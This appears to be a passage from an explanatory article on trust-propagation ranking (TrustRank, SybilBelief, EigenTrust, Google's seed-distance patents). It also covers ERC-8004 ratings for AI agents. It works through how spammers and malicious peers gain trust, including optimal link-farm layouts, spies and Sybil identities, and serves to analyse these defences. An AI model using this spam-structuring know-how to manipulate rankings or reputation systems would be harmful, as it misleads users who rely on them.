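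So a site's outgoing links are good evidence of whether it is spam, which is what Anti-Trust Rank needs. The method has trouble with the exceptions, where a good page links to a bad one. In the seven-page web, only page 4, a good page, links to known-bad page 5. Running Anti-Trust Rank from page 5 gives good pages 2 and 4 a distrust score of 0.15 each. Bad page 6 gets 0.03, and bad page 7 gets zero because it doesn't link to anything. Nearly all the distrust that spreads from page 5 goes to page 4, the victim of the attack edge, and its good neighbours.

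Sending distrust forward, from a bad page to the pages it links to, would catch pages 6 and 7. But spam pages often link to good ones. Here page 6 links to page 3, which would end up with a distrust score of 0.10, higher than the 0.08 that pages 6 and 7 would each get. Real sites usually have far more links than these pages, so each mistake would matter less, but neither direction is reliable by itself.

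### How far distrust should travel

Distrust between people raises a further problem because it may not be transitive as trust is. Suppose Ann distrusts Ben and Ben distrusts Cara. If Ben's values are the opposite of Ann's, she might like Cara. But if Ben has poor judgment and even he looks down on Cara, Ann should avoid her.

Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004) point out in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* that under ordinary multiplication two negatives make a positive, so someone distrusted by a person you distrust counts as trusted. Multiplying along a chain can also give absurd results. If Ann trusts Ben, Ben trusts Cara and Cara distrusts Ann, the result is that Ann distrusts herself.

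They tested several alternatives on data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and could mark other reviewers as trusted or distrusted. Epinions paid reviewers according to how many people read their reviews, and it added the distrust option about six months after launch, partly because people were gaming the payment system. The data contained 841,372 judgments among about 132,000 users, and 85% of the judgments were positive.

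Guha and colleagues picked 3,250 judgments at random, hid each one in turn, and tried to predict it from the rest of the data. Always guessing "trust" would be wrong only 15% of the time, so they also reported results for a set of 996 judgments, half of which were distrust. They compared three ways of treating distrust. The first spreads only trust. The second, one-step distrust, lets a user's distrust lower the score of the person they distrust but goes no further, since there is little point in asking for the opinions of somebody you distrust. The third spreads distrust along chains in the same way as trust.

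Together with different ways of following chains and turning scores into yes-or-no predictions, this made 81 methods. The most accurate used one-step distrust. With its other settings unchanged, the three treatments gave these errors:

| Treatment of distrust | Error on all 3,250 judgments | Error on the balanced 996 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread only trust | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| One-step distrust | 6.4% | 14.7% |
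| Spread distrust like trust | 7.9% | 18.0% |

On the balanced set, one-step distrust made 33 fewer mistakes than spreading only trust. The real advantage may be smaller, because Guha and colleagues picked the best of 81 methods using the same judgments they report results on. When they gave more weight to short chains, spreading distrust like trust sometimes did better than one-step distrust. But in one version that followed only direct chains, such as "Ann trusts Ben, Ben trusts Cara", spreading distrust like trust was wrong 36.5% of the time, more than twice the error rate of guessing "trust" every time.

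The method of turning scores into predictions mattered more than the treatment of distrust. Guha and colleagues got their best results by sorting the people a user had already judged into score order, finding where the new person's score fell, and predicting the majority judgment among the nearest neighbours. With one-step distrust, this method had a balanced error of 14.7%, compared with 25.3% for a cut-off based on the site-wide share of positive judgments.

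The method in the top row of the table also uses this procedure, so it benefits from the user's negative judgments even though it doesn't spread them. When it used the site-wide cut-off instead, its balanced error was 50%, no better than guessing "trust" for everybody. Most of the value of the negative judgments therefore came from using them to set the cut-off between good and bad scores. TrustRank could use its rejected sites to set a cut-off without spreading distrust.

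### Good and bad seeds together

If people have checked both good and bad items, it seems wasteful to start from only one kind. *Propagating Trust and Distrust to Demote Web Spam* (Wu, Goel and Davison, 2006), from the same group as Topical TrustRank, uses both kinds to rank web pages. The simplest way to combine the two scores is to subtract distrust from trust, but the result inherits the errors of both. If we subtract the Anti-Trust Rank scores from the TrustRank scores in the seven-page web, page 7, which is bad, ranks second, just behind page 3. The score of page 4, an approved seed, falls almost to zero.

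Gong, Frank and Mittal (2013), in *SybilBelief*, take a different approach to finding Sybil identities on social networks. They estimate the probability that each account is genuine, given everything that its neighbours suggest. Known accounts keep their labels, and every other account starts at 0.5. The method assumes that two linked accounts usually have the same label, with a strength w that Gong and colleagues set to 0.9. If an account's neighbours all have known labels, the rule is

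$$\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fake})} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{g-b}$$

where g is the number of genuine neighbours and b is the number of fake ones. With w at 0.9, the fraction in brackets is 9. An account with one genuine neighbour has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of being genuine. Adding a fake neighbour brings it back to 50%. Two genuine neighbours and no fake ones give odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%.

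Most neighbours have no known label, so each account sends each neighbour a message summarising the evidence from its other neighbours, and the estimates settle over about ten rounds. The estimates are exact if the network has no loops, but real social networks have many, so the estimates are approximate and in principle might never settle.

This avoids the ambiguity of a zero score in TrustRank, because an account that no information reaches stays at 0.5, while one surrounded by known fakes falls towards zero. The method requires links that run both ways, like friendships, so it would need changes to work on hyperlinks.

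Gong and colleagues tested SybilBelief on three real networks, from Facebook, Slashdot and a research institution's email. They attached a copy of each network to itself, treated the copy as fake, and added attack edges at random between the two halves. With 100 genuine and 100 fake accounts labelled, SybilBelief ranked accounts more accurately than Cao and colleagues' SybilRank, which starts only from genuine accounts. It was also more accurate than a method that starts only from fake ones. When 10 of the 100 labels of each kind were wrong, the other two methods became much less accurate, but SybilBelief's accuracy hardly changed because the correct labels outweighed the wrong ones.

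In a separate test on artificial networks with 1,000 genuine accounts, it tolerated far more wrong labels. Even with 49% of them wrong, it rejected fewer than three genuine accounts, although it let through roughly three times as many fakes as with perfect labels. It also let through many more fakes when one kind of label outnumbered the other by more than ten to one.

Gong and colleagues attribute SybilBelief's advantage over its rivals to its use of both kinds of seed, but it also beat both rivals when it had no known fakes. That version treated randomly chosen accounts as fake, repeated this ten times and combined the results. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the way SybilBelief combines evidence. However, half the accounts in these networks were fake, so about half the random picks would have been correct, compared with about one in ten on a network where a tenth of the accounts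 are fake.

None of the fake accounts in these experiments belonged to a real attacker, because Gong and colleagues could not find a network that recorded both genuine trust between users and which accounts were fake. The attack edges were also random, whereas a real attacker can choose whom to befriend.

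## Setting how fast trust falls with distance

The longer the path from a seed to a page, the more likely it is that one of its links leads to a bad page. Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate this with the cruder scheme mentioned earlier, which they call M-step trust. Pages within M links of a good seed score 1, pages found bad score 0, and the rest score 1/2 because their quality is unknown. They try it on the same seven-page web, but this time a person checks pages 1, 3 and 6 and finds that 1 and 3 are good and 6 is bad.

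| M | Pages with a score of 1 | Share of these that are good | Share of all good pages included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 80% | 100% |

At three links, the scheme crosses the attack edge from page 4 to page 5 and gives a spam page the same score as the seeds. A fourth link would add page 7, leaving only 67% of the trusted pages good. Stopping at two links works perfectly here, but on a real network nobody knows in advance where the bad links are. Gyöngyi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing trust gradually with distance.

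### Dampening and splitting

"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" describes two ways to reduce trust with distance from the seeds. The first, dampening, multiplies trust by a number β below 1 at every link. If a seed has trust 1 and β is 0.8, a page one link away gets 0.8 and a page two links away gets 0.64. Trust falls because it is less certain that pages further from the seeds are good.

Dampening needs an extra rule for pages that trust can reach by more than one path. Suppose a seed links to page X directly and also links to page Y, which links to X. The direct path is worth 0.8 and the longer one 0.64. Gyöngyi and colleagues suggest taking either the higher value, 0.8, or the average, 0.72. Averaging oddly gives X a lower score than it would have without the link from Y.

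The second method, splitting, divides a page's trust equally among the pages it links to. Gyöngyi and colleagues reason that people who link to only a few pages probably chose them carefully, while a page with hundreds of links is more likely to include some bad ones. They offer no measurements to support this, but it fits Gan and Suel's finding that incoming links were useful evidence only when sites with many outgoing links counted for less.

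With splitting, a page's trust is the sum of the shares it receives, so an additional link from a trusted page always raises it. If one seed with two outgoing links and another with three both link to page X, then X gets 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.83. Dampening at 0.85 reduces that to 0.71.

TrustRank uses both methods, with the damping factor α in the role of β. Gyöngyi and colleagues chose this combination because it let them reuse PageRank programs that others had already made fast enough for the whole web.

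For an individual page, splitting usually reduces trust more than dampening does. If every page has ten links, splitting alone leaves a page two links from a seed with 1% of the seed's trust, and dampening with α = 0.85 lowers this to 0.7%. But splitting only divides the same trust among more pages, so the total that can reach a given distance depends on α.

### A limit on the trust of distant items

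To find that total, we can take TrustRank's equation, t = αTt + (1−α)d, and keep substituting the right-hand side for t. This gives

$$t = (1-\alpha)\left(d + \alpha\,Td + \alpha^2\,T^2d + \alpha^3\,T^3d + \dots\right)$$

The first term is trust that is still at the seeds, the second is trust that has travelled along one link, and so on. An item at least k links from every seed receives nothing from the first k terms, because trust has not had time to get there. The entries of d add up to 1, and passing trust along links never increases the total. All items at least k links away therefore share at most

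$$(1-\alpha)\left(\alpha^k + \alpha^{k+1} + \alpha^{k+2} + \dots\right) = \alpha^k$$

The random surfer model leads to the same limit. To be at least k links from every seed, the surfer must have followed at least k links since the last restart, which has probability αᵏ. With α at 0.85, the combined trust of all items at least five links away is at most 0.44, however many there are. The limit is 0.20 for ten links and 0.04 for twenty.

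The real total is often much lower. In the seven-page web with seeds at pages 2 and 4, pages 6 and 7 are both two links from the nearest seed. Their combined limit is 0.72, but their combined score is only 0.11. Much of the trust goes back and forth between pages 2 and 3 instead of moving outward, and some disappears at page 7. TrustRank also runs for only 20 rounds, and trust moves one link per round, so any page more than 20 links from the nearest seed scores zero.

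### Trust falls faster than goodness

Whether this decline is too steep depends on how quickly items get worse with distance. Suppose 2% of the links from good items lead to bad ones, and bad items never link to good ones. A walk from a good seed then has probability 0.98ᵏ of being at a good item after k links.

| Links from the seed | Most trust that items at least this far away can share | Chance that the walk is still at a good item |
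|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 67% |
| 34 | 0.004 | 50% |

The middle column gives a total for a group and the last gives a probability for one walk, so they are not directly comparable. They can be compared in a single chain of pages, each linking only to the next. The page ten links from the seed has 20% of the seed's score but an 82% chance of being good.

Even 82% may be too low, because spam pages often link to good ones. If 20% of the links from bad items led back to good items, the chance of being at a good item would never fall below 91%, however long the walk. But if 10% of the links from good items led to bad ones, and none led back, the chance would fall to 35% after ten links.

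A mismatch between trust and goodness doesn't necessarily spoil the ranking. In the chain, pages closer to the seed score higher and are more likely to be good, so any α below 1 puts them in the right order. The choice of α matters when distance conflicts with other evidence. Suppose page X is two links from one seed, and page Y is seven links from each of two other seeds, along separate paths. Every page on these paths has only one outgoing link. With α at 0.85, X gets 0.72 of what a seed receives from the restarts and Y gets 0.64, so X ranks higher. With α at 0.98, X gets 0.96 and Y gets 1.74, so Y's two independent sources of trust outweigh X's shorter distance.

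It may seem natural to set α to 0.98 when 98% of good items' links are good, so that trust falls at the same rate as goodness. But this would let much more trust end up in the wrong place. If ε is the share of good items' links that lead to bad ones, and none lead back, the share of all trust held by good items is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With ε at 2%, good items hold 90% of the trust when α is 0.85, but only about half when α is 0.98. Trust that enters a closed group of spam pages stays there until the next restart, which comes after about six links at 0.85 and about 49 at 0.98. A low α therefore limits how much trust collects among bad items, but it also misses some distant good ones.

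### Where 0.85 came from

Gyöngyi and colleagues took their value of α, 0.85, from the original PageRank paper rather than weighing these considerations. They noted that it had since become standard in work on PageRank. They tested how many rounds the seed-selection calculation needed, but report no tests of other values of α. In PageRank, α describes a surfer's habits, which have no particular bearing on how often good sites link to spam. The graph software company Neo4j still uses 0.85 as its default for PageRank, with a default maximum of 20 rounds, the same number that TrustRank used.

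Measuring ε could be the first step toward a better-founded replacement. A checker would take a random sample of links from items known to be good and see where they lead. If 10 out of 500 led to bad items, the estimate would be 2%, and the true figure would probably be between 1% and 4%. At five minutes a site, this would take about 42 hours. Comparing the rates for pages with few and many outgoing links would also test the reasoning behind splitting trust.

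Choosing α from the error rate also requires deciding how bad it is to miss a good item compared with trusting a bad one. A more direct approach is to run the algorithm with several values of α and see which best separates the good from the bad among items that a person has checked. None of these items should be seeds, and some should be set aside to test the chosen value.

Gyöngyi and colleagues could have tried this with the data they had. To evaluate TrustRank, they had checked a separate sample of sites, 748 of which had usable verdicts. They measured success as the share of pairs of sites that the algorithm did not put in the wrong order. Only 135 of the 748 sites were spam, though, so half the sample would contain fewer than 70 spam sites. That might be enough to show that 0.5 was much worse than 0.85, but probably not to choose between 0.85 and 0.9.

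A higher α would also take longer to compute. After 20 rounds at 0.85, the starting scores can contribute at most 4% of the total trust. Reaching that level at 0.98 would take about 160 rounds.

### Distance to the kth-closest seed

Google's patent *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* (2015) uses each page's distance from the seeds as its score. The method assigns a length to each link and finds the shortest path from the seeds to each page. A shorter distance is supposed to indicate a better page. Google filed the original application in October 2006 and obtained a continuation in 2018.

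A link's length can depend on how many links the source page has, so lengths can do the work of both dampening and splitting. One possible choice makes the relationship to TrustRank exact. If every link from page q has length

$$\ln\frac{\omega(q)}{\alpha}$$

where ω(q) is the number of links on page q, then a path of total length D carries a fraction e⁻ᴰ of the seed's trust. For example, if a seed has two links and the next page has three, the path has length 0.86 + 1.26 = 2.12 when α is 0.85. It carries 0.12 of the trust, just as in TrustRank, where the fraction is 0.85²/6. TrustRank adds up the trust from every path, whereas a shortest distance depends on the best path alone. A thousand more links to a page make no difference unless one of them creates a shorter path.

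If a page's rank depended only on a path from the nearest seed, a single bad link close to that seed could put a spam page near the top. The patent's claims instead use the distance to the kth-closest seed, where k is greater than one and less than the number of seeds. Alpert and Hajaj (2014), in *Distributed parallel determination of single and multiple source shortest paths*, a related Google patent, write that a ranking would generally use a seed other than the closest, and in some versions the third closest. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is to protect against a single bad link or bad seed.

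Suppose a spammer gets a link from one seed. The spam page is then one link from that seed and six and seven links from the next two. A good page is two, three and three links from its nearest seeds. If k is 1, the spam page ranks higher, because its nearest seed is one link away and the good page's is two. If k is 3, the good page ranks higher, because its third-nearest seed is three links away and the spam page's is seven. To match it, the spammer would have to get within three links of two more seeds.

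This protection can fail when the paths from different seeds share a bad link. If three seeds all link to the same popular message board, a spam link on that board puts the spammer two links from all three. A larger k also worsens coverage bias, because a good page may be one link from the only seed on its subject but far from the third-closest seed.

### What the shortcut saves

The 2015 patent contrasts its method with a version of PageRank that calculates separate scores for each seed. That version solves the entire system once per seed, so a thousand seeds take a thousand times as much work as one. The patent presents this as an obstacle to using many varied seeds.

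TrustRank avoids the problem by putting all its seeds into one calculation, but the resulting score doesn't show which seeds the trust came from. A page with a strong connection to one seed can have the same score as a page with moderate connections to three. Distances to several seeds distinguish these cases, and separate scores for each seed would too.

The distance method can track many seeds with little storage because each page needs only its nearest few. Alpert and Hajaj describe a system that stores, for example, the three closest seeds to each page and their distances, so a page needs only three entries even if there are a thousand seeds. When a computer finds a shorter path to a page, it updates that page's entry, adds the length of each outgoing link to the new distance, and sends the total to the linked page. It can discard a fourth seed because any page reached through this one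 would be closer to the three stored seeds than to the fourth by that route.

Alpert and Hajaj also avoid much of the repeated work of following links. Their computers look up a page's links only when its entry has changed, and pass on short distances before long ones because a shorter path might soon replace a long one. They designed the system for networks with hundreds of billions of nodes and trillions of links, divided among thousands of computers. Another patent, *Scalable system for determining short paths within web link network*, applies the same calculation specifically to web pages.

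### Evidence about what Google uses

A patent is weak evidence that a company uses the patented method. Search Engine Journal's *Link Distance Ranking Algorithms* reports Google's official position that it does not use everything it patents, and that it sometimes uses an idea differently from how the patent describes it.

Stronger evidence comes from the US antitrust case against Google. The U.S. Department of Justice released notes of a call on 18 February 2025 between the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim and James Allan, a computer science professor who was Google's expert witness. The notes describe PageRank as a signal of "distance from a known good source". According to the notes, this signal feeds into Google's Quality score, a measure of a page's trustworthiness that depends mostly on the site rather than on the user's query.

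Kim also explained that Google's engineers develop most ranking signals by fitting a curve to data such as page content, users' clicks and human raters' judgments, then working out what thresholds to use. Doing the same for distance would mean fitting the decline in trust to human checks, which Gyöngyi and colleagues did not do. But the notes contain only one sentence about PageRank, and it is unclear from that sentence whether Google fitted that signal the same way.

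In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) quoted that sentence in its opinion on remedies. Judge Amit Mehta was deciding what data Google would have to share with competitors. He excluded Google's quality measures because the company builds them largely from sources other than user data. His example was PageRank, which he called "a key quality signal" and described as based on the number and importance of the links to a page.

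The opinion also contains the line that "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself", which comes from a question the plaintiffs' lawyer asked Allan. PPC Land mistakenly reported it as Allan's testimony and presented it as evidence that PageRank matters less than people assume. Mehta quoted the question because it suggested that even the plaintiffs accepted that few quality signals rely on user data. He did not quote Allan's answer, and he made no finding about whether links or page content count for more. The description of PageRank as a modest part of the quality score therefore has little support in the opinion.

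Kim's phrase fits the patent well, but it would also fit a system like TrustRank, where scores tend to fall with distance from the seeds. Mehta's description sounds more like the original PageRank of 1998, which has no seeds. Neither Kim nor Mehta mentions the patent when discussing PageRank, and neither gives the number of seeds, the value of k or the way Google measures distance.

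## How attackers gain trust by getting close to seeds

An attacker can collect trust from a seed without becoming one. The algorithm sends trust along every link, good or bad, so one attack edge near a seed lets trust reach everything the attacker has built behind it.

### Getting links from honest people

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, divide the web according to what a spammer can change. Spammers fully control their own pages and can't change most other people's. But strangers can add to some legitimate pages, including blogs, guest books, wikis and unmoderated message boards. In the paper's example, a spammer comments on a blog, complimenting the blogger on a nice story and linking to a casino site with an invitation to read about the spammer's trip to a Las Vegas casino. A moderator could easily mistake the spammer for an ordinary reader.

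Web directories are a more valuable target. Some let site owners submit their own sites, and a careless or deceived editor may accept a spam site. The spammer then has a link from a page that probably ranks highly. If the ranking uses every site in the directory as a seed, as Topical TrustRank did, the spam site becomes a seed and doesn't need an attack edge.

An attacker can gain trust by buying an expired domain name even if the old site was never a seed, because links to it from other sites often stay up for some time. The people who made those links may have chosen carefully, but they were judging the previous owner's site.

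A spam link in a comment on somebody else's page lasts only until somebody deletes it, but a honey pot can keep attracting links for as long as its content is useful. Visitors can't see its links to the spam, so they have no reason to regret linking to it.

In a network built on ratings, attackers can earn attack edges by giving good service for a while. Simone and colleagues describe sellers who build a reputation on small deals and then cheat on large ones. EigenTrust's basic rating is vulnerable to this because it counts every transaction equally. If a seller delivers a hundred $5 books to a customer and then takes $2,000 for a laptop that never arrives, the customer's rating of the seller only falls from 100 to 99.

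### What an attack edge is worth

Let F be the total trust that honest items send along the attack edges, before damping. If a page with a trust score of 0.02 has ten links and one of them is bad, F is 0.002. Suppose the attacker's pages contain no seeds, link only to one another and have no dead ends. Their total trust R comes from the attack edges and from their own links, and both are multiplied by α:

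$$R = \alpha(F + R), \quad\text{so}\quad R = \frac{\alpha F}{1-\alpha}$$

With α at 0.85, the group ends up with 5.7F. This is more trust than the attack edges supply in any one round, because trust that enters keeps circulating until the surfer restarts. A higher α makes this worse, raising the total from F at 0.5 to 49F at 0.98.

The formula doesn't include the number of pages, so a spammer with three pages gets the same total trust from the same attack edges as one with three million.

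Spammers usually care about one target page, though, and its score depends on how they arrange the others. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, work out the best arrangement for ordinary PageRank. Every bad link from outside should point directly to the target. The helper pages should link only to the target, and the target should link only to helpers. Its score is then

$$p_0 = \frac{1}{1-\alpha^2}\left[\alpha F + \frac{(1-\alpha)(\alpha k + 1)}{N}\right]$$

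where k is the number of helpers and N is the number of pages on the web. The second term comes from random jumps that land on the spammer's pages. Each extra helper adds about 0.46/N to the target's score, so building thousands of them pays off.

When the surfer restarts only at seeds, the second term disappears and the target gets αF/(1−α²), or 3.1F, for any number of helpers. A single helper is enough because its only job is to send the target's trust back. Other arrangements produce lower scores for the target:

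| Arrangement | Target's score | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone, with no links | 0.85F | 0.85F |
| Target and one helper, linked both ways | 3.1F | 5.7F |
| Target and 1,000 helpers, each linked both ways | 3.1F | 5.7F |
| Target and two helpers in a one-way ring | 2.2F | 5.7F |
| Honey pot that receives all the honest links, linked both ways with the target | 2.6F | 5.7F |

The honey pot lowers the target's score by 15%, because trust has to travel one link further. A spammer would accept this if useful content brought in more links than posting comments on message boards.

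Two spammers can raise their scores by linking their target pages to each other. Suppose they have attack edges worth F₁ and F₂, and their targets link only to each other. The first target then scores 3.1F₁ + 2.6F₂, compared with 3.1F₁ if it used a helper of its own. The second gains in the same way. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina find that both spammers also benefit under ordinary PageRank, provided their targets stop linking back to the helpers. This helps explain why spammers exchange links. With seeds, however, a partner is useful only for the trust that honest sites send it, so spammers with no attack edges gain nothing by linking to each other.

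### The seven-page web under attack

The bad pages in the earlier seven-page web were poorly arranged for the spammer. Page 6 passed its trust to page 3, a good page, and page 7 had no outgoing links. Suppose the spammer makes pages 6 and 7 link only to page 5, which still links to both. All other links stay the same, including page 4's one bad link to page 5.

| Page | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
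| 1 (good) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (seed) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 3 (good) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 4 (seed) | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 5 (bad) | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 6 (bad) | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 7 (bad) | 0.05 | 0.16 |

F is page 4's entire score, 0.125, because page 4 has no other links. Multiplying F by 5.7 gives the bad pages a total of 0.71, up from 0.24, and multiplying it by 3.1 gives page 5 a score of 0.38. The three bad pages now rank in the top three, above both seeds. The good pages lose trust because page 6 no longer passes any back to page 3.

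Adding a thousand more helpers wouldn't raise page 5's score further, but one bad link from a seed has already given the spammer 71% of all the trust in this web.

Most attack edges bring in far less trust. With 178 seeds, as in the AltaVista experiment, each seed gets at least 0.15/178, or 0.00084, from the restarts. If a seed has 100 links and one leads to a spam page with a helper, the spam page scores about 0.000026. With 31 million sites, the average score is at most 0.000000032, so the spam page still scores about 800 times the average. In ordinary PageRank, a spammer with no outside links would need about 1,700 helpers to reach that multiple.

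An attack edge is much less valuable farther from the seed. If the bad link is instead on a page one step from the seed, and that page also has 100 links and no other source of trust, the spam page scores only about seven times the average. Seeds make extra spam pages worthless, but they make links on or near the seeds especially valuable to spammers.

### Cheats, part-time cheats and spies

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust against several kinds of attacker in a simulated network, which had 60 ordinary good peers, three seeds and 42 malicious peers in its base setting. They gave the attackers some advantages. Each malicious peer connected to the ten best-connected peers when it joined, so it received many requests, and it answered a large share of them. A user who received a fake kept trying until a good copy arrived, so a single search could lead to several fake downloads.

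| Threat model | What the malicious peers do | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| A: individuals | Upload only fakes and rate other fakers highly when they meet them | About 10% of downloads are fake |
| B: collective | Upload only fakes and rate one another highly from the start | About 10% of downloads are fake |
| C: camouflage | Act as in B but sometimes upload good files | Up to 28% of downloads are fake |
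| D: spies | Some upload only good files and vouch for cheats who upload fakes | 5,000 fake downloads for about 400 good uploads |
| E: Sybil attack | Upload a fake, leave and return under a new name | Not simulated |
| F: virus spreaders | Upload one infected file in every 100 | Not simulated, and EigenTrust does not address it |

Kamvar and colleagues simulated the collective with malicious peers making up from zero to 70% of the network. At 40%, about 87% of downloads were fake when users chose sources at random, compared with about 10% when they used EigenTrust. Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining fakes to honest mistakes, since the simulated good peers sent a bad file 5% of the time.

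This fits the formula, because peers who upload only fakes get no positive ratings from honest users, so F and 5.7F are both zero. Their high ratings of one another have no trust to multiply. Kamvar and colleagues report that the collective's scores rise sharply without the seeds.

Attackers can earn some positive ratings by uploading good files part of the time. If a peer uploads good files half the time, about half of the users who download from it only once get a good file and rate the peer positively. This mix did the most damage, making 28% of downloads fake. The test network had 50 ordinary good peers, three seeds and 20 malicious peers, so these attackers did more damage than the collective despite making up a smaller share of the network.

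But uploading good files to gain trust also took more work. In one run, malicious peers who were honest about 30% of the time uploaded 1,850 good files to get 5,000 fake ones downloaded. Their ratings also fall over time, because a user who keeps downloading from a peer that is dishonest more than half the time will eventually count more bad files than good. Kamvar and colleagues conclude that attackers have little reason to be honest more than 20% of the time, since the extra good uploads outnumber the extra fake downloads.

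Spies avoid this problem by never uploading a fake. If honest users' ratings send trust F to the spies, the spies hold αF, or 0.85F, and pass it all to the cheats. The cheats rate only one another, so they end up with 4.8F of the group's 5.7F. Bad ratings for the cheats don't affect the spies or their support for the cheats, however many users give them.

"The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks" reports that attackers using spies needed 400 good uploads to get 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 for attackers who were honest part of the time. Of the attacks measured, the one using spies needed the fewest good uploads for that many fake downloads. However, some of the difference may be because the spy network had 40 malicious peers and the part-time network had only 20.

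Kamvar and colleagues also report a puzzling result. Of the ten mixtures of spies and cheats they tried, they single out one that caused almost as many fake downloads as the others with only about 100 good uploads. They list it as having 40 cheats and no spies, but cheats never upload good files. Either the label is wrong or the spies contributed less than the explanation suggests.

Later simulations give a clearer picture. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues, in *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, used the same kind of simulated network with 100 good peers and five seeds. Their good peers made mistakes only 2% of the time. These are the shares of downloads that were fake with EigenTrust alone:

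| Malicious share of the network | Collective | Part-time honesty | Spies and cheats | Spies, with cheats who also vouch for good peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 23% | 6% |
| 25% | 7% | 11% | 39% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 22% | 56% | 36% |
| 70% | 15.5% | 25% | 60% | 50% |

When 10% of the peers were malicious, using spies raised the share of fake downloads from 6% to 23%. An attacker that used spies and controlled 10% of the network did about as much damage as one that cheated only part of the time and controlled 50% to 70%. Kamvar and colleagues had called the attack efficient but still found EigenTrust better than choosing sources at random. Donato and colleagues conclude that EigenTrust performs badly against spies.

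In the last column, the attackers also give good ratings to honest peers. This makes them harder to spot, because a group whose members vouch only for one another looks suspicious. But it also sends some of their trust back to honest peers, and the attack does less damage at every size tested.

### Waiting before cheating

Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) simulated EigenTrust in an online marketplace where buyers and sellers rate each other. Of the 100 users, ten were attackers and 32 were pre-trusted. The attackers behaved honestly for the first 50 transactions, on the theory that few people would buy from a stranger with no history, and then began cheating.

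The scores of attackers who worked alone fell towards zero. When attackers colluded, their scores jumped as they started cheating, then declined as bad ratings came in. The scores of part-time cheats and groups with spies jumped in the same way but then stayed high. In versions where the attackers also sometimes gave honest ratings, their scores swung up and down. Suzuki and colleagues suggest a marketplace could use these swings to detect the attackers.

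During the honest period, the attackers earned good ratings and passed some of the resulting trust back by rating others fairly. Cheating raised their scores because they stopped giving good ratings to outsiders, which kept that trust inside the group. The spammer in the seven-page web gained in the same way by removing the link from page 6 to page 3.

Suzuki and colleagues' marketplace results are weaker evidence about EigenTrust than those of Donato and colleagues. Suzuki and colleagues report the attackers' average trust scores rather than how many buyers lost money. Their formula also leaves out the restarts, even though their settings include pre-trusted users. If the simulation left them out too, it may have overstated how well colluding attackers would do against the full algorithm.

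### The newcomer allowance

EigenTrust's 10% allowance for peers with zero trust is meant to help newcomers get started, but it also gives an opening to attackers who never obtain an attack edge.

In the Sybil attack that Kamvar and colleagues describe, one person creates thousands of peers. When someone chooses one of them for a download, it sends a fake file and disappears, and the attacker replaces it with a new identity. Bad ratings don't hurt the attacker, who never uses the same identity twice. The system correctly gives every false peer a score of zero, but the attacker can still take nearly all the downloads it reserves for peers with that score.

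False peers also make it harder for honest newcomers to get requests. If 1,000 false peers and ten honest newcomers all answer a request, the chance that one of the honest newcomers gets it is about 0.1%.

The allowance partly undoes the benefit of the seeds. Unlike ordinary PageRank, EigenTrust's scoring doesn't reward participants merely for existing, but the allowance brings back a version of that reward when users choose who supplies a file. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities hard to create, for example by requiring people to solve a puzzle that computers cannot.

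A peer can spread viruses and still keep an excellent record. If it sends one infected file in every 100, a user who downloads 100 files gives it a rating of 98. EigenTrust counts the infected file as one bad download, even though that file could ruin the user's computer. Kamvar and colleagues considered this attack less urgent because people mostly used these networks to share music and other media, not programs.

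### A rating system for AI agents without seeds

AI agents that hire one another need a way to choose whom to trust, and they face similar attacks. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose a way to rank agents in *Internet 3.0*. They warn of groups of agents that call one another repeatedly to appear popular, much like a closed group of spam pages. They also expect agents with bad records to return under new identities, which is close to EigenTrust's Sybil attack.

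ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to other chains. Its records provide evidence from actual use rather than simulations. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three of these chains up to 13 May 2026, and found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

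ERC-8004 has no seeds. Anyone with a blockchain account can rate an agent, and the basic score is the average of the ratings. According to the standard, averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks, and anyone requesting a score must specify which reviewers to count. A user with a list of verified reviewers could count only those. But the standard leaves others to work out which reviewers are reliable, and Xiong and colleagues report that the services meant to do this don't exist yet.

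The only rule the system itself enforces against fake reviews is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it. An owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they have used the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
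| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers by looking at who had funded their accounts. A new account needs some of the chain's currency to cover transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. They traced each reviewer's account back to its first funder, then to that account's first funder, and so on, and grouped reviewers whose trails led to the same source. They also connected groups across chains when the same address had funded accounts on more than one chain.

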